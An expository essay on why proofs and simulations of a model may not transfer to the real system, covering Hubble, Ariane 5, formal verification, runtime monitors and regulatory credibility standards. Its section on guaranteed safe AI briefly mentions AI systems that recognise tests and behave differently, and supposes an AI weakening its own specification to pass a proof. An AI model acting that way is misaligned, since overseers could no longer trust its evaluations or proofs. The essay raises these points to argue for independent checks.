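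This equipment included a null corrector, a device that shapes a beam of light so that a mirror with the intended curve produces a simple pattern of straight lines. Opticians polished the mirror until they saw that pattern, so the null corrector acted as a template. To be accurate, its two small mirrors and its lens had to be spaced correctly to within a hundredth of a millimetre, but the lens was 1.3 millimetres out of place.

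The most likely explanation is a mistake with a measuring rod. Technicians set the distance by shining light through a small hole in a cap and reflecting it off the rod's end. Some of the cap's non-reflective coating had broken away, and the light apparently bounced off the cap instead. The lens's positioning screws then did not reach far enough, so the technicians added spacers. Nobody seems to have investigated why a carefully designed instrument needed spacers.

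The finished mirror matched the template more closely than the contract required, but its real error was ten times the permitted amount. Perkin-Elmer had used the same device to shape the mirror and to approve it, so the test could not reveal the error. For the same reason, a simulation cannot be validated with the data used to fit it.

Two other instruments did reveal it. One was an inverse null corrector, which imitates the reflection from a perfect mirror. When technicians placed it under the main null corrector, the pattern should have been straight, but it was visibly distorted. The other, a second null corrector made only of lenses, also showed a distortion when they used it to measure the curvature at the centre of the finished mirror. Perkin-Elmer's optical division blamed both results on the instruments because it considered them less precise than the main null corrector.

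The mirror's error distorted the reflected light by about 0.4 wavelengths. Allen and colleagues found that the inverse null corrector was accurate to 0.14 wavelengths and the lens-only device to 0.02. Both were less precise than the main instrument and could not show that the mirror met its specification, but they were precise enough to show that it was badly wrong. The main instrument's greater precision did not protect against a mistake in assembling it. Disagreement from two less precise instruments is therefore a reason to check the most precise one.

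Measuring the lens position again would have exposed the mistake. Perkin-Elmer had designed the null corrector so that technicians could do this at any time, but the rod needed for Hubble was too long to fit without taking the device apart. Another possible check was to test the spare mirror that Kodak had made with different instruments. A full test of the assembled telescope would have cost about as much as its optical assembly, but a much cruder test could have found an error this large. People rejected simple checks partly because money and time were short, and partly because they did not believe a gross error was possible.

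### The trajectory missing from the Ariane tests

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 39 seconds after the flight sequence began. Two identical inertial reference systems, one active and one backup, measured the rocket's movement and orientation. Their design, and especially their software, came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

Part of that software aligned the instruments before launch. It kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because this had once been useful on Ariane 4 if a countdown stopped late, but it had no purpose on Ariane 5. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, Lübeck and colleagues, 1996) explains that it calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value became too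 large. The backup unit shut down, and the active one followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, because they believed that the values of those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The inquiry found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

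The supplier tested the real unit rigorously for environmental conditions, but never with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. In the later system tests, engineers simulated many complete flights with the right trajectory, but replaced both units with software written for the purpose. Each set of tests could look thorough on its own, but neither ran the real unit on Ariane 5's trajectory. The engineers running the system tests assumed that the units were already fully qualified, but they were qualified only for the conditions in their specification.

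A ground test could have exposed the fault by feeding the real unit simulated acceleration signals for an Ariane 5 flight while a turntable rotated it. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) disputes the inquiry's view that the causes were errors in software specification and design, and treats the accident as a case study in system engineering. Under either description, nobody had shown that a unit suited to Ariane 4 was suited to Ariane 5, so the dispute makes little difference to the safety argument.

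### Real equipment with simulated inputs

The test that Ariane's engineers left out was a hardware-in-the-loop test, in which the real equipment responds to simulated sensor signals. The equipment's output goes back into the simulation, which calculates the vehicle's next movement and the resulting signals.

Lions and colleagues describe two ways to test the inertial unit with simulated signals. Engineers could mount it on a table that turns about three axes, so that its gyroscopes sense real rotation, and replace only the accelerometer signals. Or they could replace the signals from both kinds of sensor, which is cheaper but depends more on the simulation. Both methods run the complete software on most of the real electronics. The project first chose the cheaper method but dropped it in 1992.

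The engineers had reasonable technical objections to testing with the real unit. The test electronics could not produce signals as precise as those of the real sensors. The unit worked in steps of one millisecond and the simulation in steps of six, so connecting them would have been difficult. A real unit does not fail on demand, so the engineers needed a model to simulate failures. The inquiry accepted these points but concluded that a less precise test with the real unit would have been better, because the engineers could establish the precision separately by analysis. They could also have kept the simulated unit for tests of failures.

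With the real unit in the loop, engineers no longer have to show that a model of the unit represents its mechanisms or that the model's code is correct. This is especially valuable for software faults, because someone simulating an inertial unit is unlikely to include an overflow that nobody expects, even though the real unit contains it.

Testing the real unit does not establish the rest of the correspondence claim. The simulated signals must match those the unit will receive in service, including their timing, and the tests must cover the conditions of use. If Ariane's engineers had tested the real unit with a simulated Ariane 4 trajectory, the unit would have passed. The unit on the bench must also have the same hardware and software as the one that flies.

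A hardware-in-the-loop test with the car maker's real control computer could catch a software update that makes the computer apply the brakes more gradually. It would not show that hot brakes lose force, because the brakes in the test are still simulated. The car maker could test for that by heating real brakes on a bench, but would then have to show that the bench heats them the way a mountain road does.

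## Proofs about abstract models

A test on a track, on a bench or in a simulator covers only the cases that someone runs. A formal proof can cover infinitely many cases, but they are cases of a mathematical model. For a braking controller, engineers write a model that describes how the car moves and which commands the controller may give. They also write a specification, a precise statement of what must always hold, such as "the car never hits the obstacle". The proof shows that every behaviour of the model satisfies the specification. If the engineers write the proof in a suitable language, a program can check each step, which makes mistakes in the reasoning very unlikely.

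Even a correct proof does not show that the specification captures what safety requires, that the assumptions about the environment hold, or that the running system behaves like the model.

### The dispute over program verification

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who assessed the threat did not believe the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had detected the rising moon, which the system's designers had not allowed for.

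In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) used this incident to explain what a proof of a program's correctness establishes. Nobody had proved the warning system correct, but Smith saw no reason to think a proof would have revealed the problem, because the program and its specification would have come from the same model of the sky, which left out the moon. A "proof of correctness" shows only that two formal descriptions agree, so Smith wanted computer scientists to call it a proof of "relative consistency". Graydon similarly argues that source code is itself a formal specification of what the software does, and that proving it fits a more abstract specification is different from proving a claim about a real-world system.

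Smith also shows how a specification can fail to capture what its writer intended. Suppose a program for factoring a number *C* is specified to produce *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*. The programmer proves the program correct, enters 14, and expects 2 and 7, but the program returns 1 and 14. The proof is still valid, because the specification didn't exclude 1. If the programmer then excludes 1, the program can still return −1 and −14.

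In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued that people can verify algorithms by deduction because algorithms are logical structures. But nobody can establish by deduction alone what a program running on a computer will do, he argued, because the running program is part of a physical process. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

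The article caused an uproar. *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili et al., 1989), a letter from ten researchers, called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". The letter accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, since he had cited nobody who claimed to offer an absolute guarantee. Fetzer replied that leading figures in the field, including Tony Hoare, had made such claims in different words. He also denied having called verification useless. He objected to people pursuing it in the false belief that it could guarantee how a program performs.

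*Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, by the logician Jon Barwise (1989), seems to give the best answer to Fetzer. Barwise agreed that the proofs are about models, and called the habit of forgetting this the "Fallacy of Identification". But all applied mathematics is about models, and engineers still use it to build bridges. Models of computers are better than most, because people designed the computers to behave like the models. Barwise thought it much harder to model a computer's surroundings and its users, including what they believe and want, than to model the computer itself or the solar system.

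John McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, distinguishes two kinds of specification for a program that tells pilots when they may land. The first covers only the program's inputs and outputs. For instance, the program may clear an aircraft to land only after the sensors report that the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program satisfies this is a purely mathematical question. The second requires that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on the sensors, the radio link, the pilots' obedience and the absence of aircraft that are not using the system. People can prove this too, but only within a mathematical theory of pilots and aircraft.

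Little of the original disagreement is left. Nancy Leveson, who signed the letter against Fetzer, later took almost exactly Smith's position when she wrote, in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

### When a proved property transfers

There is a simple condition under which a proof about a model does apply to the real system. Let $B_{sys}$ be the set of all behaviours of the real system, $B_{model}$ the set of all behaviours of the model, and *U* the set of unsafe behaviours. Then

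$$B_{sys} \subseteq B_{model} \ \text{ and } \ B_{model} \cap U = \varnothing \quad \Rightarrow \quad B_{sys} \cap U = \varnothing.$$

If the system can do only what the model can do, and the model can do nothing unsafe, then the system can do nothing unsafe. The proof establishes the second premise. The first is a strict form of the correspondence claim, and it needs evidence from the real system.

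The model can be very crude and still meet this condition. Suppose a car maker wants to prove that its car stops from 80 km/h within 42 metres. Its model includes every car whose brakes take at most 0.3 seconds to engage and then slow it by at least 7 m/s². The worst car in the model needs

$$22.2 \times 0.3 + \frac{22.2^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 41.9 \text{ metres.}$$

The model also includes cars that nobody could build, such as one whose deceleration jumps between 7 and 100 m/s² ten times a second. The model would be useless for predicting exactly where the real car will stop, but the car will always stop within 42 metres if its brakes keep its deceleration between those two limits.

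A model that is right on average can fail the condition. If the real car stops in 34 metres nine times out of ten and in 53 metres the tenth time, a model that always stops in 35.9 metres has the correct average. We can easily prove that this model always stops within 42 metres, but the real car exceeds that distance one time in ten.

The more behaviours a crude model includes, the harder it is to prove that all of them are safe. If the car maker allows for decelerations as low as 5 m/s², the worst car in the model needs 56 metres and the proof fails. The real car may still be safe, since it may never brake so weakly. The car maker has to find limits wide enough to include the real car and narrow enough to support the claim, and such limits may not exist.

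Inclusion also transfers only claims that something bad never happens. A car that never leaves the garage does nothing that the model rules out, so the proof that it will not hit anything still applies, but inclusion does not show that the car will reach its destination.

### Bugs in formally verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined what happens when people run software that comes with a proof. They studied three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers, and its developers had proved that it follows a protocol for keeping the copies consistent. Such protocols are hard to program correctly because messages can arrive late, twice or not at all.

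Over more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues read the code and documentation, looked for assumptions that might be false, and wrote tests for them. They also built a tool that disturbed the network and the file system in ways the real ones are allowed to behave, for example by duplicating messages. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. They found 16 bugs:

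| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proved protocols | 0 | |
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | The specification did not require a server to carry out a repeated request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the proving program crashed, the tool reported that the software had passed |

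The connecting code, which Fonseca and colleagues call the "shim layer", was mostly unproved, and the proofs relied on false assumptions about how it behaved. Chapar, for instance, used an algorithm that requires a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. One lost message could therefore leave a server with old data indefinitely.

One of the 11 bugs was in a function that a tool had generated from proved code. The function correctly listed the entries that a server had missed, but if the server had fallen behind by more than 500,000 requests, it ran out of memory and crashed. The proof covered the function's results, and the model did not include memory.

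Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of the program so that it no longer filtered out repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug, because they had known about the omission and understood the promised property differently. A programmer who relied on the property's usual meaning could still have built a faulty application.

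The absence of protocol bugs in the proved systems is impressive. Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four unproved systems in real use. They warn against comparing totals, because the unproved systems are much larger and do much more. Still, the proofs seem to have removed the kind of error they covered. IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved components, had no bugs in its connecting code.

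Fonseca and colleagues also built a set of tests that checks the assumptions behind a proof rather than the proved code, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. One method is to damage the program on purpose and see whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the specification probably omits something.

### Checking the model while the system runs

Engineers who cannot show in advance that a system will always fit its model can check whether it fits while it runs. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method for deriving such checks from a model already proved safe. The main example is a water tank that must not overflow, but the method works the same way for a braking controller.

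Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle. Its speed is *v* and the obstacle is at distance *d*. At least every $\varepsilon$ seconds, the controller decides whether to hold the speed or brake. In the model, braking slows the car by at least *b*, so the car needs at most $v^2/(2b)$ to stop. The controller may hold the speed only if

$$d \ge v\varepsilon + \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

because the car may travel another $v\varepsilon$ metres before the controller's next decision.

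The proof considers one decision at a time. If the car has enough room to stop and the controller holds the speed under this rule, the car still has enough room at the next decision. If the controller brakes, the car's stopping distance shrinks at least as fast as its distance to the obstacle. So a car that starts with enough room to stop always has enough. With $b = 7$ m/s² and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ seconds, a car travelling at 20 m/s must start braking while the obstacle is at least 30.6 metres away.

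The next step is to turn the model into conditions on measurements. Let $d_0$ and $v_0$ be one pair of readings, and $d_1$ and $v_1$ the next pair, *t* seconds later. The readings fit the model if *t* is at most $\varepsilon$ and one of these holds:

- The controller held the speed when the rule allowed it, $v_1 \le v_0$, and $d_1 \ge d_0 - v_0t$.
- The controller braked, $v_1 \le v_0 - bt$, and $d_1 \ge d_0 - v_0t + bt^2/2$ (with a small change for the moment when the car stops).

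ModelPlex derives conditions like these automatically, along with a proof that readings which satisfy them fit the model. The difficult reasoning happens beforehand, so the car only has to do a little arithmetic. A simpler check for whether the car has hit the obstacle would detect the problem too late to brake.

Mitsch and Platzer use three checks, which they call monitors. The controller monitor tests each command before the car carries it out, so the car's everyday controller can be a complicated program that nobody has proved safe. If that program commands the car to hold 20 m/s at a distance of 29 metres, the monitor discards the command and a fallback that has been proved safe applies the brakes.

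The model monitor compares successive readings. After 0.1 seconds of braking from 20 m/s, the speed should be at most 19.3 m/s. If it is 19.6 m/s, the car is slowing at only 4 m/s², perhaps because the road is icy, and the proof no longer applies. But a car slowing at that rate needs 50 metres to stop and may have only 30.

For this reason, a prediction monitor checks whether the car could become unsafe before the next decision if it deviated from the model by up to a stated amount. The fallback needs a similar margin. To work with brakes that deliver only 6 m/s², it has to start braking at 35.3 metres instead of 30.6. Engineers still have to choose a limit on the deviation, because, as Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge, no guarantee is possible without one.

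Sensor errors are another problem, because the monitors compare the model with the readings. Suppose the distance sensor always reads one metre too far. At a reading of 30.6 metres, the controller holds the speed for another 0.1 seconds. The car then brakes exactly as the model requires and hits the obstacle at about 13 km/h. Every change between readings is correct, so the model monitor detects no error. The engineers can add the sensor's largest possible error to the required distance, but they have to determine that error from other measurements.

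Random errors need a different remedy. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.2 m/s in either direction, a strict monitor will raise false alarms, so the engineers have to allow a tolerance of 0.4 m/s between readings. A drop of 0.3 m/s in 0.1 seconds would then pass, although it could mean that the brakes are delivering 3 m/s² instead of 7. Comparing readings one second apart would reveal the fault, but the car travels almost 20 metres in that time.

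The guarantee also depends on having a safe fallback. A car can usually brake, but not if its brakes have failed. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a medical device cannot remove a dose it has already delivered. Without a safe fallback, a monitor can report that the proof no longer applies but cannot make the system safe.

Where a fallback exists, engineers can extend the proof to the program that runs on the machine. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) did this in *VeriPhy* with a chain of proofs from the model to the executable code, and tried the result on ordinary robot hardware. The proofs don't show that the physical environment fits the model, so monitors check this while the robot runs.

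### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar approach for AI systems in general. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification "with respect to the world model" or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

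Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests cannot give enough confidence in a powerful AI system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Tests are even weaker evidence about a system that can recognise them and behave differently. A proof about a world model also covers the cases in that model that nobody tested, so it would add confidence if the world model were good enough.

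One objection is that for many important uses of AI, nobody can build such a model. The effects of medical advice from an AI system depend on how patients understand the advice and whether they follow it. The effects of a new molecule designed by an AI system depend on what the molecule does in a living body. There are no reliable equations for either. Barwise's point about modelling users applies here too, and these systems affect far more of people's lives than the software of 1989 did.

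Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model has to cover only the effects that matter to the specification. They say it should over-approximate those effects where possible, by including more behaviours than the real world has. The same reasoning explains how the crude braking model could support a proof without predicting anything accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow several world models at once, or a probability distribution over them, when nobody knows which is right.

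The reply works well where physics limits what can happen. A self-driving car's world model can include every pedestrian movement at up to 13 metres per second, which is faster than any sprinter, so it need not predict what a pedestrian wants. The proof would then cover pedestrians who are drunk, distracted or trying to get hit, though the car might have to drive very slowly past every busy pavement.

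It works much less well for an AI system that talks to people. Nothing comparable limits what someone may do after reading an answer. A world model that includes everything a reader might do also includes terrible acts, so the verifier would reject any system that answers questions. To get a useful proof, the modellers would have to exclude some reactions as impossible or give them low probabilities. They would need evidence about people to justify this, which the proof could not supply. Guaranteed safe AI therefore seems most promising for narrow claims with explicit assumptions, such as that a car will not cause a certain kind of collision. Researchers could then measure progress by how many assumptions they remove.

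AI systems could also learn their world models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that improve a predictive model as they act and build a simpler symbolic version for proofs. It cites research in which the error from such a simplification can be measured, so a verifier could account for it. This would improve on a hand-written model of unknown accuracy. But the agent can measure errors only in situations it has experienced, so a guarantee for new ones would still be an extrapolation.

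Writing proofs has become much easier. In 1989 McCarthy thought that program verification was held back by the difficulty of constructing proofs that a computer can check and by the lack of good ways to specify programs that interact with the real world. AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs of new results in research mathematics, so the difficulty of writing proofs limits the verification of software and controllers less and less. Engineers could use these systems to verify more of the connecting code in which Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs. They could also prove properties of more detailed models, which would otherwise take too much work.

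A program that checks proofs does not establish whether the specification and the model are the right ones. If an AI system had to write a factoring program and prove only that it met Smith's first specification, it could pass with a program that always returns 1 and *C*. If the AI system also wrote the specification, it could make the task easier without anyone noticing, so someone else should check what the specification leaves out. Similarly, an AI system could easily prove the braking theorem for a model whose brakes deliver at least 7 m/s² or for one whose brakes deliver at least 9 m/s², but someone has to measure the car's brakes to find out which theorem applies.

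## Standards and laws for accepting simulation evidence

Before relying on a simulation result, a regulator has to decide how much evidence is needed to show that the simulation corresponds to the real system. Some simulations only help engineers choose what to test next, while others are the main evidence that a system will not kill anyone. Most standards therefore require engineers to assess a simulation under fixed headings, and to provide more evidence when more depends on the result.

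### NASA's eleven factors

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) is the third full version of the standard that the agency wrote after the Columbia accident. Engineers rate eleven factors from 0 to 4. Five concern the development of the model, and six concern its use for a particular result:

| Stage | Factor | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Data pedigree | Can engineers trace the data behind the model to the real system? |
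| Development | Verification | Does the program meet its specification, with small enough numerical errors? |
| Development | Validation | Do the results agree with measurements, and how similar is the measured system to the real one? |
| Development | Technical review | Who reviewed the work, and how independent were they? |
| Development | Process management | How well did the team control its procedures and versions? |
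| Use | Use assessment | Does this use fit the model's limits and resemble earlier uses? |
| Use | Input pedigree | Where did the inputs for this run come from? |
| Use | Uncertainty | How well do the engineers know the uncertainty of the result? |
| Use | Robustness | How well do they know which inputs change the result most? |
| Use | Technical review | Who reviewed the analysis? |
| Use | Process management | How well did the team control the analysis? |

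For every factor, level 0 means "insufficient evidence". The higher levels have their own definitions, and a model must meet all the conditions of a level to reach it. For validation, level 1 requires a sound concept of what to model. A braking simulation could reach level 2 by matching measurements on a similar car, and level 3 by matching the real car on a representative test track. Level 4 takes measurements on the real car in its normal surroundings, across its whole range of operation and for every output. (At levels 2 to 4, a more detailed model that has itself reached the level can replace the measurements.)

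NASA sets no minimum levels. Each project chooses a threshold for each factor and reports the gap between that threshold and the level it achieved. If a project's threshold for validation is level 3 and it reaches level 2, the decision-maker sees both numbers. Engineers are not supposed to combine the levels for different factors.

Whether a project has to follow the standard depends on how critical the simulation is. NASA suggests judging this with a matrix that combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a bad decision, each rated on a five-step scale. Influence is "controlling" when there are no data on the real system or a similar one, and no other model. Under the matrix, a controlling model needs full compliance if the consequence is at least moderate, but a model with minor influence doesn't need it even if the consequence is catastrophic, because the decision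 rests mainly on other evidence.

Besides the result and the grades, the report to the decision-maker must include an estimate of the uncertainty, or a plain statement that none is available. It must also give the findings of any technical reviews, the qualifications of the people involved, and the risks of relying on the result, with the reasons for accepting those risks. If engineers use the model outside its permitted uses or tested range, they must attach a warning that states which limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this may affect the result. Under this rule, Columbia's managers would have read that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the tests. Including dissenting opinions is recommended but not required.

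In the use assessment, a model can get a grade of 3 out of 4 even if the new use lies outside the range in which engineers have validated it. Only level 4 requires the use to lie within that range, while level 3 requires only that it lie within the range in which they have verified the model. The compulsory warning covers this case, but a manager who looks only at a chart of the grades could miss it.

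For a validation comparison to count as "favorable", the uncertainty intervals of the model and the measurement must at least partly overlap. As with the track tests of stopping distance, a less precise measurement makes this easier to achieve. A project can prevent this by setting a stricter criterion. NASA requires projects to record their criterion but doesn't require it to be strict.

### Risk-based rules for medical devices

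Makers of medical devices use models to predict, for example, whether a stent will crack or an implant will heat up in a scanner. ASME's standard for such models, V&V 40 (2018), also combines the model's influence on a decision with the consequences of a wrong decision, but it begins with a narrow question that the model is meant to help answer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on this standard in its 2023 guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, which is not legally binding.

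The manufacturer first states the question it wants to answer, such as whether a pump damages too many blood cells. It then defines the context of use, which covers what the model will contribute to the answer and what other evidence will be available. Next, it rates the "model risk" based on the model's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong decision. Finally, it sets a goal for each of 13 credibility factors, with more demanding goals for higher risk. For the number of test samples, the lowest goal might be to test a single device and the highest to test enough devices for a statistical analysis.

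The same model can be adequate in one context and inadequate in another. Morrison and colleagues (2019), several of them from the FDA, illustrated the method with a blood pump that had two uses. In a version of their example with invented numbers, a model predicts that the pump will cause 5 units of damage to red blood cells. Laboratory tests have shown that the real damage can be up to 40% higher, so the pump may cause up to 7 units.

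If surgeons use the pump for a few hours during an operation, the patient can tolerate 10 units, so the model is accurate enough. If the pump has to support a failing heart for months, the limit might be 6 units, and the same prediction no longer shows that the pump is safe. The manufacturer could redesign the pump, or improve the model until its error is at most 15%, which would lower the worst case to 5.75 units. It could also test the pump with real blood and rely less on the model in the decision.

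A risk rating determines how thoroughly to check a model, not how accurate the model has to be. If the limit for the long-term pump were 50 units, an error of 40% would hardly matter. Because a mistake could still kill the patient, the manufacturer would need strong evidence that the error is no larger than 40%, but it would not need a more accurate model. A manufacturer that misreads a risk-based standard could spend a lot of money on detail that does not affect the decision.

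The FDA's guidance also lists calibration and validation results as separate kinds of evidence, so a manufacturer can't present a fitted curve as an independent test. The guidance covers models based on physics or other known mechanisms and excludes purely data-driven ones, such as most machine learning models. In January 2025 the FDA proposed a similar procedure for AI models that support applications for new drugs.

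### The UN rules for driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum adopted two sets of rules because countries belong to different treaties. One of them, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Under the process described in a United Nations notice (2026), it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of these countries object within six months of 30 July 2026, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

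The companion regulation, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for members of another treaty, including the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, explains that each member then starts its own process to put such a regulation into national law. A member that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing.

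A manufacturer has to show that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists the main obligations. The manufacturer must have an audited system for managing safety over the vehicle's whole life, record safety-relevant data in the vehicle, and monitor and report how its vehicles perform in use. It must also show that its test environments, including virtual ones, meet credibility criteria.

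The results go into a safety case. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the manufacturer must show that its track and road tests are credible, as well as its simulations. This is sensible because a test track is also a model of a real street, with a foam dummy, for example, in place of a pedestrian.

The three kinds of test make up for each other's weaknesses. A manufacturer can vary one situation thousands of times in simulation, then repeat some of those variations on a track with the real vehicle and compare the results. Road trials are slower and harder to control, but they include situations that nobody thought to simulate.

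The UN rules contain fewer fixed tests than Euro NCAP's scheme for crash avoidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the draft guidance and the negotiations, quotes a co-chair of the working group as saying that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. A driverless system may operate on a motorway or in a city centre, so a fixed list of tests would be incomplete, and manufacturers could tune their systems to it. The disadvantage is that the authority has to judge, case by case, whether a simulation is close enough to reality.

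European law gives a more detailed idea of what credibility criteria can look like. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) has manufacturers of fully automated vehicles assess five properties of a virtual toolchain, the set of connected programs that simulate the vehicle and its surroundings:

- its capability, or what it can simulate and with what risks;
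- its accuracy in reproducing real data;
- the correctness of its data and algorithms;
- its usability, including the training its users need;
- its fitness for the conditions in which the vehicle will drive.

The regulation also has a matrix of influence and consequence much like NASA's. It describes validating the models of the sensors, the vehicle and the environment first separately and then in combination. The combined tests are necessary because the parts affect each other. A camera model may be accurate while the car is level but wrong when the car brakes and its nose dips, and a test of the camera model alone could miss this.

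Under the UN rules, an assessor audits the manufacturer's evidence and runs confirmatory tests. In a European Commission proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the assessor chooses these tests according to the driving feature, the conditions it is designed for and the claims in the safety case. Some tests may be virtual if they stay within the toolchain's scope and capability.

A virtual confirmatory test can reveal a fault in the driving software or a result that the manufacturer misreported, but not an error in the simulator, because the assessor is using the same simulator. Only physical tests can reveal that kind of error, and assessors will run few of them. If an assessor picks 20 simulated tests at random, repeats them on a track and finds agreement every time, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). It would take about 300 agreements in a row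 to bring that limit down to 1%. An assessor who picks the hardest cases is more likely to find an error, but can't calculate an overall rate of disagreement from the results.

Regulators have not settled how to judge simulations in other areas of vehicle safety. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* reports on a May 2026 workshop about letting manufacturers replace some physical tests with simulations under other UN rules. Most participants wanted to start from the text on driverless systems, but they still had to agree on credibility levels, uncertainties, safety margins and the skills auditors need. GlobalAutoRegs later listed most of these issues as outstanding, along with the qualifications of the authorities. Because a simulation's acceptance depends on these issues, two authorities could apply the same text and reach different verdicts.

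### Comparisons of simulated and real driving

Few experiments have repeated the same tests in simulation and on a full-size self-driving car. Fremont and colleagues did so in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They simulated many versions of scenarios involving a pedestrian, then repeated some of the safe and unsafe ones at a closed test site. About 62% of the runs based on unsafe simulations were also unsafe on the track, and about 93% of those based on safe simulations were safe.

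The simulator was clearly useful for finding dangerous situations. But the 7% of runs that were safe in simulation but not with the real car matter more for a safety claim. The experiment had only a few track runs, so the true rate could be much lower or several times higher.

How often simulated and real tests disagree also depends heavily on which tests people choose. Suppose a simulator predicts the closest distance between a car and a pedestrian, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.5 metres. If the simulated car passes 5 metres from the pedestrian, the real car will practically never hit the pedestrian. If it passes at 0.3 metres, the real car will hit the pedestrian about 27% of the time. A manufacturer could therefore report almost perfect agreement by choosing easy scenarios, without improving its simulator. Assessors learn more from comparing the simulated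 and real distances than from counting how often both tests were "safe".

A newer experiment tried to separate the causes of disagreement. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco tested two kinds of driving software on a small vehicle with a camera and a laser scanner. They used four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Vehicle's movement | What the sensors receive |
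|---|---|---|
| Software only | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle in the loop | Real | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real surroundings with virtual objects added |
| Real world | Real | Real |

If a failure appears in the software-only test and disappears once the real vehicle moves, the simulated vehicle dynamics are the likely cause. If it disappears only with real sensor data, the problem is probably the simulated sensing. Lambertenghi and colleagues found failures that occurred in one arrangement but not in another. Mixed reality made the sensing more realistic and kept the tests as safe, because the obstacles were still virtual. But the vehicle was small and drove indoors, so the experiment is also a model of a car on a road. It is stronger evidence that sensing and dynamics can both make test results differ than it is of how often they do so in full-size cars.

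Different simulators can also give different results for the same test. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2021), Borg and colleagues ran the same tests of a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. Both helped them find weaknesses in the system, but the same scenario could lead to a safety violation in one simulator and not in the other. Differences in vehicle dynamics and in how the simulated road users moved contributed to this. A manufacturer that used only one of the simulators would have had no sign that its results depended on that choice.

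Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2024) repeated identical tests within each of two open-source simulators and found that inconsistent results were common. Engineers should therefore measure how often a simulator's results change between identical runs before they attribute a mismatch with track tests to the simulated sensors or brakes.

Using two simulators may help. Biagiola and colleagues (2024) found that two simulators combined predicted failures in a third simulation, a digital copy of a small physical car, better than either did alone. This result shows better agreement among simulators and only indirectly supports a claim about real driving.

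### Objections to grading

A credibility grade mostly reflects how carefully people worked, and careful work can still produce an inaccurate model. In *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations: Credibility Assessment Scale*, Babula, Bertch and colleagues describe the scale in the original 2008 standard and stress that it "does not purport to measure credibility". The scale was based on the premise that, other things being equal, results from a more rigorous process deserve more trust. That premise is plausible, but the scale does not give a regulator a number to compare with a safety margin.

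Their main example was a model of vibrations in the James Webb Space Telescope, which could blur its images. The first scale had eight factors, and the lowest grade counted as the overall score:

| Factor | Grade |
|---|---|
| Verification | 1.3 |
| Validation | 3.0 |
| Input pedigree | 3.0 |
| Uncertainty | 2.3 |
| Robustness | 2.3 |
| Use history | 4.0 |
| Management | 3.0 |
| Qualifications of the team | 4.0 |

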